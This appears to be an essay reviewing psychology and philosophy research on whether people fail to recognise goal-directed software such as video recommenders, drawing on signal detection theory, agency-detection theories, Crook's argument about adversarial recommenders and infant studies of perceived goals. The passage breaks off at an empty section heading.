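# Do People Overlook Goal-Directed Systems That Have No Face, Body or Visible Motion?

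## What it means to overlook an optimizer

People attribute goals to one another, to animals and, fairly often, to things that have none. Psychologists have studied this habit for decades, mostly with faces, bodies and moving shapes. Much software now steers towards an outcome without a face, a body or visible motion. Examples include the program that picks the next video, the algorithm that trades shares and the training process behind a language model. Psychology, philosophy and computer science all bear on the empirical questions of whether people overlook that such systems pursue goals, and whether this changes what they believe about the risks of AI.

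The Roomba, a low, round robot vacuum cleaner, moves partly at random to cover more of the floor. Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007), in *My Roomba Is Rambo*, interviewed 30 owners by telephone or email, and 18 of them felt that the machine had intentions, feelings and a character of its own. The researchers recruited enthusiasts from an online forum, so that share may not hold for owners in general. Owners saw personality in the way a Roomba bumped into the same wall again and again. One man called one of his Roombas "crazy" and the other "refined", although he knew that they ran much the same software. The owners were right that a Roomba does something for a purpose, but they read temperament into the random part of its movement.

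In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, the philosopher Crook describes a neural network that engineers have trained to maximise the time a user spends watching by choosing what they see on a platform such as YouTube. A network like this can adjust to one viewer for years. It has no body and doesn't visibly move, and the viewer may well think of it as a setting of the site, like the subtitles.

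### The terms

An optimizer is a process or system that selects among options to raise or lower a measured quantity, called its objective. For Crook's recommender (software that chooses what a user sees next), the options are videos and the objective is watch time. More exactly, training pushes the network towards choices that maximise an expected total, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where r₀ is the time watched after the current recommendation, r₁ is the time watched after the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later minutes count for less. Because the total includes future watch time, a recommendation that reduces watch time by a minute now can still score well if it brings the viewer back tomorrow.

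A system is goal-directed if it reliably brings about an outcome across changed circumstances. The term doesn't imply consciousness or feeling. Dung adds in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that goal-directedness can be checked by seeing whether the system keeps to the state it aims for when something disturbs it. Optimizers and goal-directed systems overlap but are not the same. A training process is an optimizer because it adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce prediction error. This doesn't settle whether the resulting network is itself goal-directed.

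Animate cues are features that prompt people to see an agent: faces, eyes, bodies, self-started movement, and motion that responds to what others do. In *ELEGNT* (2025), a study of a robot without a human shape, participants found it hard to ascribe human characteristics to robots that moved little and called them a "tool". Expressive movement reminded many of a puppy or a child. Conversation is also a strong cue. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) ranks social cues as the strongest triggers of agency detection, so people's reactions to a chatbot are a poor guide to how they see software that works silently in the background.

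Agency attribution is an observer's judgement that something acts for a goal. The judgement can be automatic or considered, and the two need not agree. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 AI systems alongside animals, people and a corporation. Their agency ratings for AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, did not differ significantly from those for a chicken. They rated Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, level with a human toddler. These are considered judgements about systems that a questionnaire had just presented to them. Crook is concerned with automatic judgements. Someone who rates AlphaZero level with a chicken could still scroll through a feed for an hour without sensing that anything in it is pursuing a goal.

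### Three ways to overlook one

A person may not know that the system exists. A viewer who believes that everyone sees the same videos in order of upload has nothing to attribute a goal to, and telling her about the recommender would remove that obstacle.

Other viewers know that software picks the videos but treat it as a passive tool, like a filing system. Its smooth operation probably encourages this. In Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley gives the example of a driver who infers nothing about a car when it starts, but gives it a mind and gets angry with it when it doesn't. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, report five studies in which an object's unpredictability, or a reward for predicting it correctly, made people more inclined to ascribe a mind to it. They add that the object must also be able to evoke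 a humanlike image. A feed that works well gives viewers no breakdown to explain and very little they could picture as human.

Another case is attribution to the makers, in which the viewer notices a purpose ("they want to keep me watching") but credits it to the company or its programmers. This is partly correct, since people at the company chose the objective, but the viewer is mistaken if they also credit those people with choosing the means. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses the term underspecification for the degree to which a system can reach a goal its designers gave it without instructions on how to do so. For example, a network may find a sequence of videos that keeps a particular viewer up until two in the morning without any programmer having thought of that sequence or that viewer.

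All three people might answer "no" if a survey asked whether their feed is trying to achieve anything, but they differ in ways that matter for AI risk. The person who credits the makers already suspects that the feed serves somebody's purpose and may look to the company for a remedy. The person who sees a tool has no such suspicion, and he will learn nothing new from being told again that the feed uses "an algorithm".

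### Misses, false alarms and the threshold for "yes"

Psychologists have a standard way to score judgements of this type, signal detection theory, which *Beyond detection rate* sets out in a short primer. An observer says whether a signal is present, and the signal either is or is not there, which gives four outcomes. With goal-directedness as the signal, they look like this:

| | The system is goal-directed | The system is not goal-directed |
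|---|---|---|
| **Observer attributes a goal** | Hit: a runner slows down for a dog that growls to keep her off the path | False alarm (over-detection): a driver believes that his dead car means to spite him |
| **Observer attributes no goal** | Miss (under-detection): a viewer takes a watch-time recommender for a fixed list | Correct rejection: a student sees no aim in a pocket calculator |

The hit rate H is the share of goal-directed systems to which observers attribute a goal, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of the other systems to which they do so. A low hit rate alone does not reveal why people miss things. They may be unable to tell the two sorts of system apart, or they may tell them apart tolerably well and demand a lot of evidence before they say "yes". Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the usual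 formulas for separating the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from goal-directed systems and the average evidence from other systems. The threshold, c, is zero for an unbiased observer, negative for one who says "yes" readily and positive for a cautious one.

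The figures below are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things with animate cues | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Disembodied systems | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

d′ is 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.81 before rounding, for the animate things and −0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.03, for the disembodied systems. The lower d′ would mean that people have poorer evidence about software, or use that evidence less well, and so have trouble telling a recommender from a fixed list. The higher c would mean that they also need more evidence before they judge software to be goal-directed.

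The effect of a campaign or a warning label would depend on which of the two it changed. If people became as ready to see goals in software as they are in animate things (c of −0.38) while the evidence stayed as weak as before, hits would rise from 0.4 to about 0.81, but false alarms would also rise, from 0.1 to about 0.45. If instead the evidence became as clear as it is for animate things while people kept their caution, hits would rise only to about 0.55, and false alarms would drop to about 0.05. Such caution would be sensible if few programs pursued goals or if false suspicion had serious consequences.

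Two perception experiments support the need for the distinction, though neither involved software. In *I see moving people*, Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) showed 74 participants clusters of moving dots, half of which contained the outline of a walking person. They told one group to expect a walker in 75% of the displays and the other in 25%. The first group said "yes" more readily, and the gap was widest where visual noise hid the figure most. Heavier noise also lowered sensitivity and made participants more reluctant overall to say "yes". So a pattern like the invented one, with both a lower d′ and a higher c, could arise just because people see little of what a system does.

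Nartker and colleagues studied people who deny having noticed something. In their first experiment, a red line appeared on the screen during another task, and 28.6% of subjects said they had seen nothing unusual. When asked which side the line was on, 63.6% of these subjects chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a later experiment, 71% of subjects shown an extra object reported it, and 7.2% reported one when there was none. This gives a response criterion (c) of 0.45, which means subjects were biased toward saying "no". People who say that a feed doesn't want anything may likewise be somewhat sensitive to its steering. Asking them which of two feeds steers, when only one does, would be a better test than asking whether a feed wants anything.

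### Who holds the answer key

In both experiments the researchers knew the right answer because they had put the line or the walker there themselves. With software, researchers don't start with a known answer. They can say that an observer overlooked an optimizer only if they know, independently of what the observer thinks, that the system has a goal, and establishing that is the main difficulty in the subject.

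A researcher's definition of "goal-directed" can greatly change an observer's measured sensitivity. In another invented example, a researcher counts 50 of 100 programs as goal-directed. An observer attributes goals to 20 of those 50 and to 5 of the rest, which gives the hit rate of 0.4 and the false-alarm rate of 0.1 from the table. A second researcher uses a stricter definition and counts only 25 of the 50 as goal-directed, leaving out 25 to which the observer had not attributed goals. Hits are now 20 out of 25 and false alarms 5 out of 75. The observer's answers are the same, but sensitivity rises from 1.03 to about 2.34, which is higher than the figure for animate things.

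Definitions vary in how much they require. Chan and colleagues define goal-directedness as the degree to which a system acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. On Dung's stricter account, a system has a goal when attributing one helps to predict, understand or control what it does, and he treats such goals as objective patterns in behaviour that exist whether or not anyone notices them. A chess program that is after the opponent's queen has a goal in this sense, but a pocket calculator does not, because there is no state that it continually seeks out or maintains. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer a profile of seven capacities, including goal-directedness, planning and learning. They grant some agency to a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks it for dust, but none to a speck of dust drifting in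 the same room, even if the two follow similar paths.

An image classifier is a borderline case. Engineers train it to reduce its error rate, so it arguably fits Chan and colleagues' wording to some degree, but Chai and Railton observe that people do not usually count such systems as agents, because they only predict and categorise. Formal measures of goal-directedness try to provide the missing criterion using only a system's behaviour.

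### Four possible answers

Crook gives the clearest defence of the view that people miss the goal. He argues that modern AI systems lack the surface features by which people recognise agents, yet have the capacities that make an agent hard to deal with. The decisive step in his argument is that users come to harm *because* they fail to recognise the system as an agent. He concedes that this is the most contentious part of his case and that the evidence for it is only suggestive. He also accepts that people overestimate machines, and he attributes both errors to the lack of a familiar category, whether tool or agent, that fits current systems.

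Others hold that over-attribution is the usual error. According to *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026), people who cannot see how a machine works tend to read intention, or even morality, into simple automated actions. *Religion and Morality* reviews a possible evolutionary explanation, which is that mistaking a predator for a rustling tree was more dangerous for our ancestors than the reverse, so selection may have favoured minds that err towards seeing agents. If this tendency held for software in general, false alarms would be common even where there is no face or movement, and the invented figure of 0.1 would be far too low.

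On a third view, people do see the system's purpose but attribute it to the makers, and many would add that they are right to. Chan and colleagues cite earlier authors who hold that the designers of a computational artefact control its behaviour. They also cite a survey in which respondents tended to place moral responsibility on developers, and a study of emergencies in which people followed robots into further danger because they attributed the robot's agency to a designer they assumed was capable. Chan and colleagues reply that developers do not fully control systems that learn. They also insist that calling a system agentic shifts no responsibility away from people, just as an employer can remain liable for an employee.

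The last possibility is that the system has no goal, and people who seem to overlook one are correct. One critic whom Chan and colleagues quote defines algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the philosopher Montemayor's argument that GPT-3, an early large language model, had no communicative intentions, because it lacked communicative goals and could not take part in a joint purpose. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* objects to deflationary arguments about language models, arguing that people cannot switch off their detection of agency at will. That may be so, but a claim about observers doesn't settle whether the system has a goal. The answer may also vary between systems. A program that has no intention to communicate can still steer reliably towards longer watch time.

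## Theories of why people see some agents that are not there and miss others that are

The best-known explanation of why people see agents that are not there comes from the cognitive science of religion. In 1980 Stewart Guthrie proposed that belief in gods and spirits grows out of a tendency to mistake things for human-like agents. As Andersen recounts in *Predictive coding in agency detection* (2017), Guthrie thought of perception as a bet. Mistaking a stick for a snake wastes a moment, but mistaking a snake for a stick may be fatal, so natural selection would have favoured ancestors who assumed a snake when unsure. Guthrie held that people first try to interpret nearly everything they meet as human-like, because agents matter most to them.

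In 2000, the psychologist Justin Barrett named the supposed mechanism the hypersensitive agency detection device. Many later writers say "hyperactive" instead of "hypersensitive". Barrett expected the device to be most active when people are hunting or think something is hunting them.

The two versions make different predictions about software. If people try a human-like interpretation on everything, they should see purposes in a video feed as readily as they see faces in clouds. Barrett's device responds to small cues, such as a branch snapping in a dark forest, and it isn't obvious what in a video feed would set it off.

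### Why a jumpy observer still misses things

A short derivation from ordinary decision theory puts a number on "better safe than sorry". Let p be the probability that the thing in front of an observer is an agent. Ignoring a real agent costs her C_miss, reacting to a false one costs her C_fa, and correct judgements cost nothing. If she says "no", her expected cost is p × C_miss. If she says "yes", it is (1 − p) × C_fa. Saying "yes" is cheaper when

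p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fa

which rearranges to

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, an observer should say "yes" only when an agent is more likely than not to be there. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, she should say "yes" whenever the probability of an agent is above 1/101, or about 0.01.

Even at that threshold she can miss agents, because p depends on how common agents are and on the cues she gets. Suppose that one in a thousand of the things around her is an agent, so that p starts at 0.001. She then hears a rustle that is 20 times as likely if an agent is there as if none is (a likelihood ratio of 20). This raises p to about 0.02, which is above the threshold, so she attributes agency, although she will be wrong about 50 times in 51. If another thing gives her no cue, its p stays at 0.001, a tenth of the threshold, and she will miss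 it if it is an agent. Where agents usually make a noise, silence lowers p further. If silence is a fifth as likely from an agent as from an inanimate thing, p drops to 0.0002.

The next table shows how strong a cue must be, starting from 0.001, as misses become more expensive. All the costs are invented.

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Threshold for "yes" | Likelihood ratio a cue must have |
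|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999 |
| 10 | 0.09 | about 100 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 1 (no cue needed) |

An observer would treat a thing that gives no cue as an agent only when a miss does about a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, and that observer would have to treat every stone as an agent too. In signal detection theory, the relative harm of the two errors shifts the response criterion c and leaves the sensitivity d′ unchanged. Natural selection could therefore have made people very quick to see agents without making them any better at telling a recommender that optimizes for watch time from a fixed list.

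Mistakes about software may also have different consequences. Losing an hour of sleep is much less harmful than a snakebite, and if a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.25. Guthrie and Barrett's argument concerns the consequences people faced long ago, and it doesn't settle whether people weigh mistakes the same way when they look at a screen.

### Frightening people in the laboratory

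If people have a device that guards against predators, frightening them should make them see more agents. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tested this in six experiments with 233 participants, mostly students in Amsterdam.

Four of the experiments used two-second displays of moving dots. In half the displays, 12 dots marked the joints of a walking person, and 48 to 192 others camouflaged them. Before each display in the first experiment, participants saw either a threatening picture, such as a snake or a knife, or an exciting one, such as fireworks. The second experiment compared the threatening pictures with disgusting ones, such as a dirty toilet. In the other two, participants watched the dots while listening to either Penderecki's threnody for the victims of Hiroshima or a gentle piece by Grieg. In a further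 experiment, researchers placed participants in a virtual dark basement or a virtual desert, then had them listen for voices hidden in white noise. In the remaining experiment, participants judged whether geometric shapes were moving intentionally.

Threat did not significantly increase the tendency to say "yes" in any of the six experiments. Participants found the basement the most frightening of the threats but reported slightly more voices in the desert, a difference that could easily be chance. In all five experiments with human figures or voices, participants leaned towards saying that nobody was there.

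The shapes were the exception. Participants saw intention in 96.2% of the clips that showed goal-directed movement, 10.3% of those where the shapes bounced about like billiard balls, and 55.1% of those where they moved at random. Overall, participants were slightly biased towards answering "yes", though Maij and colleagues describe the bias as close to zero. Frightening music did not change this bias, but it made participants worse at telling the intentional clips from the others.

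Across all the experiments, participants reported an agent or an intention in 26.1% of the trials that had none. False alarms were therefore common, but this rate amounts to a bias towards "yes" only if the hit rate is above 73.9%, so that misses are rarer than false alarms. For example, someone who reports a walker in a quarter of the displays without one, but misses a third of the real walkers, is biased towards "no".

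The results count against a device that mild fear triggers, but they are weaker evidence about real danger. In the second experiment, the threatening pictures made participants no more anxious than the pictures of dirty toilets did. The walkers and voices were also unrelated to the threat, whereas the sound of a branch snapping in a forest may come from the predator itself. Maij and colleagues based their sample sizes on a fairly large effect from an earlier study, so they could have missed a small one.

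The lack of any penalty for wrong answers seems to be a strength of the design, though some critics may object to it. If the experiment penalized misses heavily, any sensible participant would say "yes" more often, and the researchers could not tell a built-in bias from good judgement.

### Seeing what one expects

Andersen proposes to drop the special device altogether. He starts from predictive coding, a theory on which perception consists of guesses about what is causing the signals from the senses, corrected wherever the signals do not fit. A simplified form of Bayes' rule describes the guess:

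P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as "that is a snake", and e is the sensory evidence. The probability of the hypothesis given the evidence is proportional to how well it explains the evidence multiplied by how probable it was beforehand. When the senses are unreliable, as in fog or darkness, several hypotheses fit the evidence about equally well, and the prior expectation P(h) determines which is most probable. Someone whose shoe bumps into something at night will feel a snake if they are in a snake pit and a stone if they are in a quarry.

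On this account, people have no general bias toward perceiving agents. They falsely report agents when they expect agents and cannot see or hear well, and they falsely report falling rocks or tumbleweed when they expect those and perceive equally poorly. Andersen suggests testing this in virtual reality by having participants look for either agents or tumbleweed in a landscape that contains neither, in clear weather and in mist. If people have a special mechanism for detecting agents, mist should increase only the false reports of agents. If expectation causes the false reports, mist should also increase those of tumbleweed.

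Some evidence favours expectation as the explanation. A Danish team put a helmet on participants and told them, falsely, that it could make them feel the presence of another being. Some participants felt a presence, and people who already believed in spirits did so more often than the control group. In a 2024 experiment on voices by Szymanek, Homan and colleagues, participants who expected many voices heard some that were not there, and those who expected few missed some that were. Willard and Russell-Wilks, the critics discussed below, count this study against a general bias towards agents.

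The account implies that, for software, a person's expectations matter more than anything the software displays. Someone who has always thought of computers as tools starts with a low P(h) and will tend to miss a recommender's objective, while someone who has read about AI agents for a year starts with a higher P(h). If her prior were 0.02, above the threshold of 0.01 derived above, she would attribute a goal to a program before it had done anything, and she would also attribute one to an alphabetical list. Campaigns and news coverage would then produce false alarms along with hits, and survey results about the same program could differ considerably between years.

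Andersen adds that false alarms become lasting beliefs mainly when people cannot check them or do not care to. A woman who lies awake convinced that a burglar is tapping at her window can get up and find that it is a branch. The same should hold for misses. A viewer who mistakes a recommender for a fixed list never sees the list her neighbour gets, or the thousands of videos the program passed over, so she sees nothing on her screen that would correct her mistake.

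### Minds as a last resort

Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, go further and argue that detection has little to do with religious belief. In almost 30 years, they write, no evidence has emerged to support the hypersensitive device. People do see faces in clouds and toast, but they correct the impression within about a quarter of a second. The film in which moving triangles and a circle seem to quarrel shows little about errors, because its makers designed the shapes to move like agents. Atkinson defended the device in 2024, arguing that critics had confused its role in starting religions with its role in keeping them going. Willard and Russell-Wilks answer that neither role is credible without evidence of a bias.

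Willard and Russell-Wilks propose that when something important happens and no simpler cause is at hand, the wish to explain it leads people to the kind of explanation they know best, which is that somebody wanted it to happen. For example, they may attribute a terrible storm to an angry being. This also gives them something to do about the storm, since they can try to placate a being but have no way to change the air pressure. Willard and Russell-Wilks stress that working out what another mind believes or wants takes effort and distracts people from other tasks. Noticing that something moves towards a goal takes less effort, and many animals can do it.

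Goal-directedness, as defined above, does not require a mind. A viewer could notice that her feed keeps steering her towards longer videos without thinking that it has thoughts or feelings. Evidence that people are slow to attribute minds to software would therefore not show that they miss its goals.

Willard and Russell-Wilks do not discuss software, but their theory fairly clearly implies that people attribute purposes to it mostly after surprising and important events. Someone who cooks has no need to explain why a recommender offers her another cooking video. But a video maker who loses half her audience overnight will want an explanation. If "people have gone on holiday" satisfies her, she will stop there. If it doesn't, she may conclude that the algorithm is punishing her.

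People who know the mechanical cause of an event may still look for a purpose behind it. Willard and Russell-Wilks retell the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard's account of a granary that collapsed on some people among the Azande in central Africa. The Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports, but they invoked witchcraft to explain why the granary fell at that moment, on those people. Similarly, a user may know that a formula ranks her posts and still want to know why it ranked a particular post so low that day.

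Gods also show that a lack of animate cues, such as a face or a moving body, is not enough by itself to hide an agent. Many gods have no visible body, yet people have credited them with anger, favourites and long-term plans. People have droughts and illnesses to explain, and they have learned from tradition which gods to blame. A recommender system that is working well gives them no such misfortunes to explain and has no such tradition around it.

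### Agents in unfamiliar forms

*Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) makes a separate argument, that people are far worse at recognising agency and intelligence in unfamiliar forms than in familiar behaviour. Fields and Levin count both movement in physical space and dealings between people as familiar, in a passage that Crook quotes at the start of his paper.

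Their idea depends on a broad sense of "space". An animal that finds its way round a fence solves a problem in ordinary space, but a living thing can also solve problems among the possible states of its own chemistry. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a paper in the same line of research, gives the example of flatworms called planaria. In water containing barium, which blocks channels their cells depend on, the worms' heads burst. The worms then grow new heads that tolerate barium. They do this by turning a few genes up or down, although nothing in their evolution had prepared them for barium. An observer would see a worm lose its head and grow another, but not the search for which genes to adjust.

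*Bioelectric networks*, a review of how cells coordinate through electrical signals, offers an explanation for why people miss some agents. Human sense organs face outwards, and people are good at spotting intelligence in medium-sized objects that move at medium speeds. If people had something like a tongue that tasted their own bloodstream, they would naturally admire how cleverly the liver and kidneys manage the body.

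In signal detection terms, this is a claim about sensitivity. People miss what the liver does because they get no evidence of it, and an inward-facing tongue would supply some. The comparison with software fits only in part, because a viewer sees every video that a recommender offers her. She cannot see its objective, the alternatives, or how its choices would have changed if she had behaved differently.

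The biological cases are arguments from example, and none of them measures what observers notice. They also assume that a liver solves problems in a way that deserves to be called "intelligence", which a sceptic will deny. *Bioelectric networks* compares judging another system's intelligence to taking an intelligence test oneself, because people easily miss intelligent behaviour they cannot recognise. That warning is fair, but without an independent standard for what is intelligent, no evidence could count against the claim.

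### Crook's argument from recognition to harm

Crook applies the idea to modern AI and adds a claim about harm. His paper, a preprint posted on PhilArchive in January 2025, divides agency into eight properties and gives a video recommender a rough score on each. He then asks which properties lead people to recognise an agent automatically.

| Property | What it means | The recommender, on Crook's estimate | Prompts recognition? |
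|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | having a physical body in an environment | very low | yes |
| Autonomy | starting actions unprompted | low to moderate | yes |
| Temporal coherence | coordinating earlier and later actions | low to moderate | yes |
| Goal-directedness | reliably bringing about an outcome in varied contexts | high | yes |
| Flexibility | adjusting behaviour to context | moderate to high | no |
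| Learning | changing behaviour with experience | fairly high | no |
| Structural coherence | having parts that work together | high | no |
| Reflexivity | reflecting on one's own goals and reasons | very low | no |

The last four entries under "Prompts recognition?" mean only that Crook does not list those properties among the triggers. He thinks flexibility, learning and structural coherence, along with goal-directedness, can make modern AI hard to *negotiate*, by which he means hard to deal with while still achieving one's own goals. In animals and people these properties come with a body that moves by itself, but a recommender has them without one.

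Crook concedes that the features that prompt people to recognize an agent are only partly separate from those that make a system hard to deal with, because goal-directedness does both. He answers that people usually need a combination of triggers, and that they have to *perceive* that something keeps bringing about the same outcome. A viewer would have to notice, over many evenings, that her sessions get longer whatever she does, which is much harder than noticing that a dog keeps blocking a path.

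The harm arises when the system is adversarial to its user, which Crook defines by behaviour alone. A system is adversarial to a person if it behaves as if it were maximising a measure whose value depends on her acting against her higher-order goals. These are goals she has chosen on reflection and that take coordinated effort over time, such as health or a career. An action goes against such a goal if it makes success less likely than some reasonable alternative would have. A system that keeps a viewer watching until two in the morning before an exam can be adversarial in this sense, even if she enjoys it and nobody at the company wishes her ill.

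Crook then gives four conditions. If all of them hold, he argues, the system's combination of properties helps to explain the harm:

1. The person suffers harm because she acts against her higher-order goals while interacting with the system.
2. The system behaves as though it were maximising a measure that depends on her doing so.
3. Without the system's agent-like properties, the harm would not have happened or would have been milder.
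4. If she had recognised the system as an agent, the harm would not have happened or would have been milder.

He tests the conditions on compulsive use of video and social media platforms. The first condition requires only that people regret how they spent their time, and many do. The third excludes simple machines that hurt people by breaking down, and requires evidence that recommendations themselves lengthen use.

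The second condition is less secure than it looks, because a network that maximises watch time gains as much from an hour the viewer is glad of as from one she regrets. Crook accepts that the condition holds only because, and only where, excessive use goes against users' goals. The same recommender would then be adversarial to a student before an exam and harmless to her retired neighbour. This result is reasonable, but it means that "adversarial" describes a recommender's relationship to a particular user rather than the product itself.

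Most of the disagreement will be about the fourth condition. Crook argues that when people recognise an agent that may be working against them, they think about how it could thwart their goals, and they avoid it, resist it or compromise with it. When they recognise none, they watch themselves less closely and form bad habits more easily. So on his view, a person who recognised the feed as an agent would use it more carefully. His direct support comes from experiments in which describing the same software differently changed how people responded to it. He calls this "merely suggestive evidence" and asks for studies that vary the features by which people recognise agents.

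Recognizing an agent may not reliably make people cautious. Many Roomba owners in the study described earlier saw their machine as having intentions, but they were more likely to give it a name and a character than to keep away from it. People relax around agents they think are friendly, and a recommender system that seemed to know and like its user might keep her using it longer. The mechanism seems to require people to recognize a possible opponent, which is a more specific judgement than recognizing an agent.

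People can also be cautious without recognising a system as an agent. A viewer who believes that the company wants to keep her watching may set a timer for that reason alone. She attributes the goal to the makers, but she is as well protected as if she had attributed it to the system. If many users think as she does, the fourth condition does not hold for them. Crediting the makers can also reduce caution, as it did for the people who followed robots further into danger because they imagined that the robots had a capable designer.

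An experiment could separate these possibilities. Three groups would receive the same recommendations. One would also get a cue that the program is adapting to them to keep them watching longer, another would get a reminder that the company earns money from their time, and the third would get no message. The researchers would ask everyone beforehand how long they meant to watch, then measure how far they overran. If Crook is right, the group with the cue would overrun less than the group with no message. If the reminder about the company worked just as well as the cue, recognising the system itself would add little. Crook suggests that the law might require companies to tell users when they are dealing with a partly agent-like system, but only if research first shows that such notices make people more careful.

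### When both errors occur

Crook says people can overestimate AI systems in some contexts, as some worry, and underestimate them in others. A reviewer objected that "underestimating" agency makes little sense if agency has eight dimensions. Crook answers that people's automatic judgement of agency may well use a single scale, or be a plain yes or no, even though the system's properties vary along several dimensions.

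The threshold derivation shows how one person can make both errors. An observer with a fixed threshold of 0.01 raises dozens of false alarms about things that rustle and misses every silent agent. So evidence that people over-attribute goals to chatbots is not evidence that they notice the goals of recommender systems.

The reply is incomplete until someone specifies which contexts produce which error. If animate cues decide whether people see an agent, people will see one in a chat window that runs on a fixed script and miss a silent recommender, however oddly it behaves. Willard and Russell-Wilks's theory implies that people should start to see a purpose in the recommender once it does something important that they cannot otherwise explain. On Andersen's account, whether they see an agent there would depend on what they had already heard about such programs. Researchers could compare the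 three theories by showing a silent program that suddenly behaves strangely to some people who expect AI agents and to others who expect tools.

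## Experiments on the cues that make people see goals

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people can recognise an agent that has no body, although Crook lists a body among the features that prompt this recognition. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving pieces of cardboard a little at a time across a lit glass plate. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The triangles knock against each other, the disc goes into the rectangle, and after the two smaller shapes leave, the large triangle breaks the rectangle's walls.

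Thirty-four students watched the film twice and wrote down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, mostly people, but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story. In one typical account, two men fought over a woman. The other student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but she once called the large triangle "he".

Heider and Simmel asked another 36 students what kind of person each shape was, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. A further 44 answered similar questions after seeing the film backwards. Nearly all of them still saw human actions, but their stories varied far more. One was about a man struggling with Fate, another about a prisoner escaping his executioner. Both groups were asked about the shapes as persons, so their answers are little evidence of what people see unprompted.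 The difference between the groups does suggest that the order of events affects which goals people see.

Heider and Simmel said they were not studying whether viewers were correct. They showed no film of aimless movement for comparison, so their results give neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate.

### Chases

Later researchers reduced the film to simpler displays. In one display, a square moves towards another, which moves off before the first arrives. Adults say the first square is chasing the second. If the first square touches the second, which then moves off at once, they say the first pushed the second. Schlottmann, Cole and colleagues (2013), in *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration*, showed both kinds of event to children aged three to seven. The children chose between a drawing of a postman who had kicked a football and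 one of the same postman chasing a man. They mostly picked the football when the squares touched and the chase when the squares did not.

People also see chases where nothing is in pursuit. Torabian and Grossman (2023), in *When shapes are more than shapes*, describe the "wolfpack" displays of Gao and colleagues, in which arrows move completely at random but keep turning to point at a target. Viewers see the arrows as hunting the target, like wolves around a sheep. The arrows do track the target, but viewers are wrong if they think the arrows are trying to catch it, because random movement is no more likely to bring an arrow closer than to take it farther away. The cue for this over-detection is the direction in which the arrows point.

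### The shortest way there

Babies cannot tell researchers what they see, so researchers measure how long they look. In a habituation experiment, a baby watches the same event repeatedly until it loses interest. The researchers then change something and see whether the baby looks longer again, which they take as a sign of surprise.

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues used this method to test whether infants expect a shape to act sensibly. In the standard version, a ball jumps over a barrier to reach another ball. Once the baby has lost interest, the barrier disappears. The ball then either makes the same jump over nothing or takes a straight path the baby has not seen before.

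Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the familiar jump, now a pointless detour, than at the new straight path. This suggests that they expected the ball to reach its companion by the shortest available way. If they had remembered only the movement, the straight path should have surprised them more, because it was new.

The efficiency cue is evidence that something takes the least effortful route available to an outcome. An observer can use this cue only if she sees the outcome, the route taken and the alternatives. A ball's jump is efficient only if a barrier is in the way, so the baby must notice the barrier as well as the ball.

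Babies seem to care more about whether an action is efficient than whether a human body could perform it. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, review an experiment in which six- to eight-month-olds watched an arm reach for an object. In one version, the arm moved other objects aside for no reason. In the other, it bent around an obstacle in a way no human arm could. The babies looked longer when the arm moved objects needlessly.

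A baby can expect this without thinking the ball has a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) argues that infants start with purely teleological explanations, which explain a thing by what it is for, and only later extend them to minds. The paper illustrates the difference with the riddle about why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" is a teleological explanation, while "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a state of mind.

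Equifinality means reaching the same outcome by different routes when circumstances change. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe a study in which babies aged six to twelve months watched a hand or a paper tube repeatedly poke the same object from several directions. When the hand or tube then approached a different object, the babies looked longer, as if they had expected it to approach the first one again. An observer can detect equifinality only by watching several episodes and noticing what they have in common.

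Looking times can also fail to reveal a goal that a baby has seen. Babies who watch something approach the only object on a table do not look longer when it later approaches a newly added object. Some researchers conclude that the babies saw no goal because, with no obstacle in the way, they had no evidence that the movement was efficient. Robson and Kuhlmeier doubt this, since a direct reach for a lone object is as efficient as a reach can be. They suggest that the babies may have understood that the thing was trying to reach *an* object without remembering which one.

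### Why moving by itself is not enough

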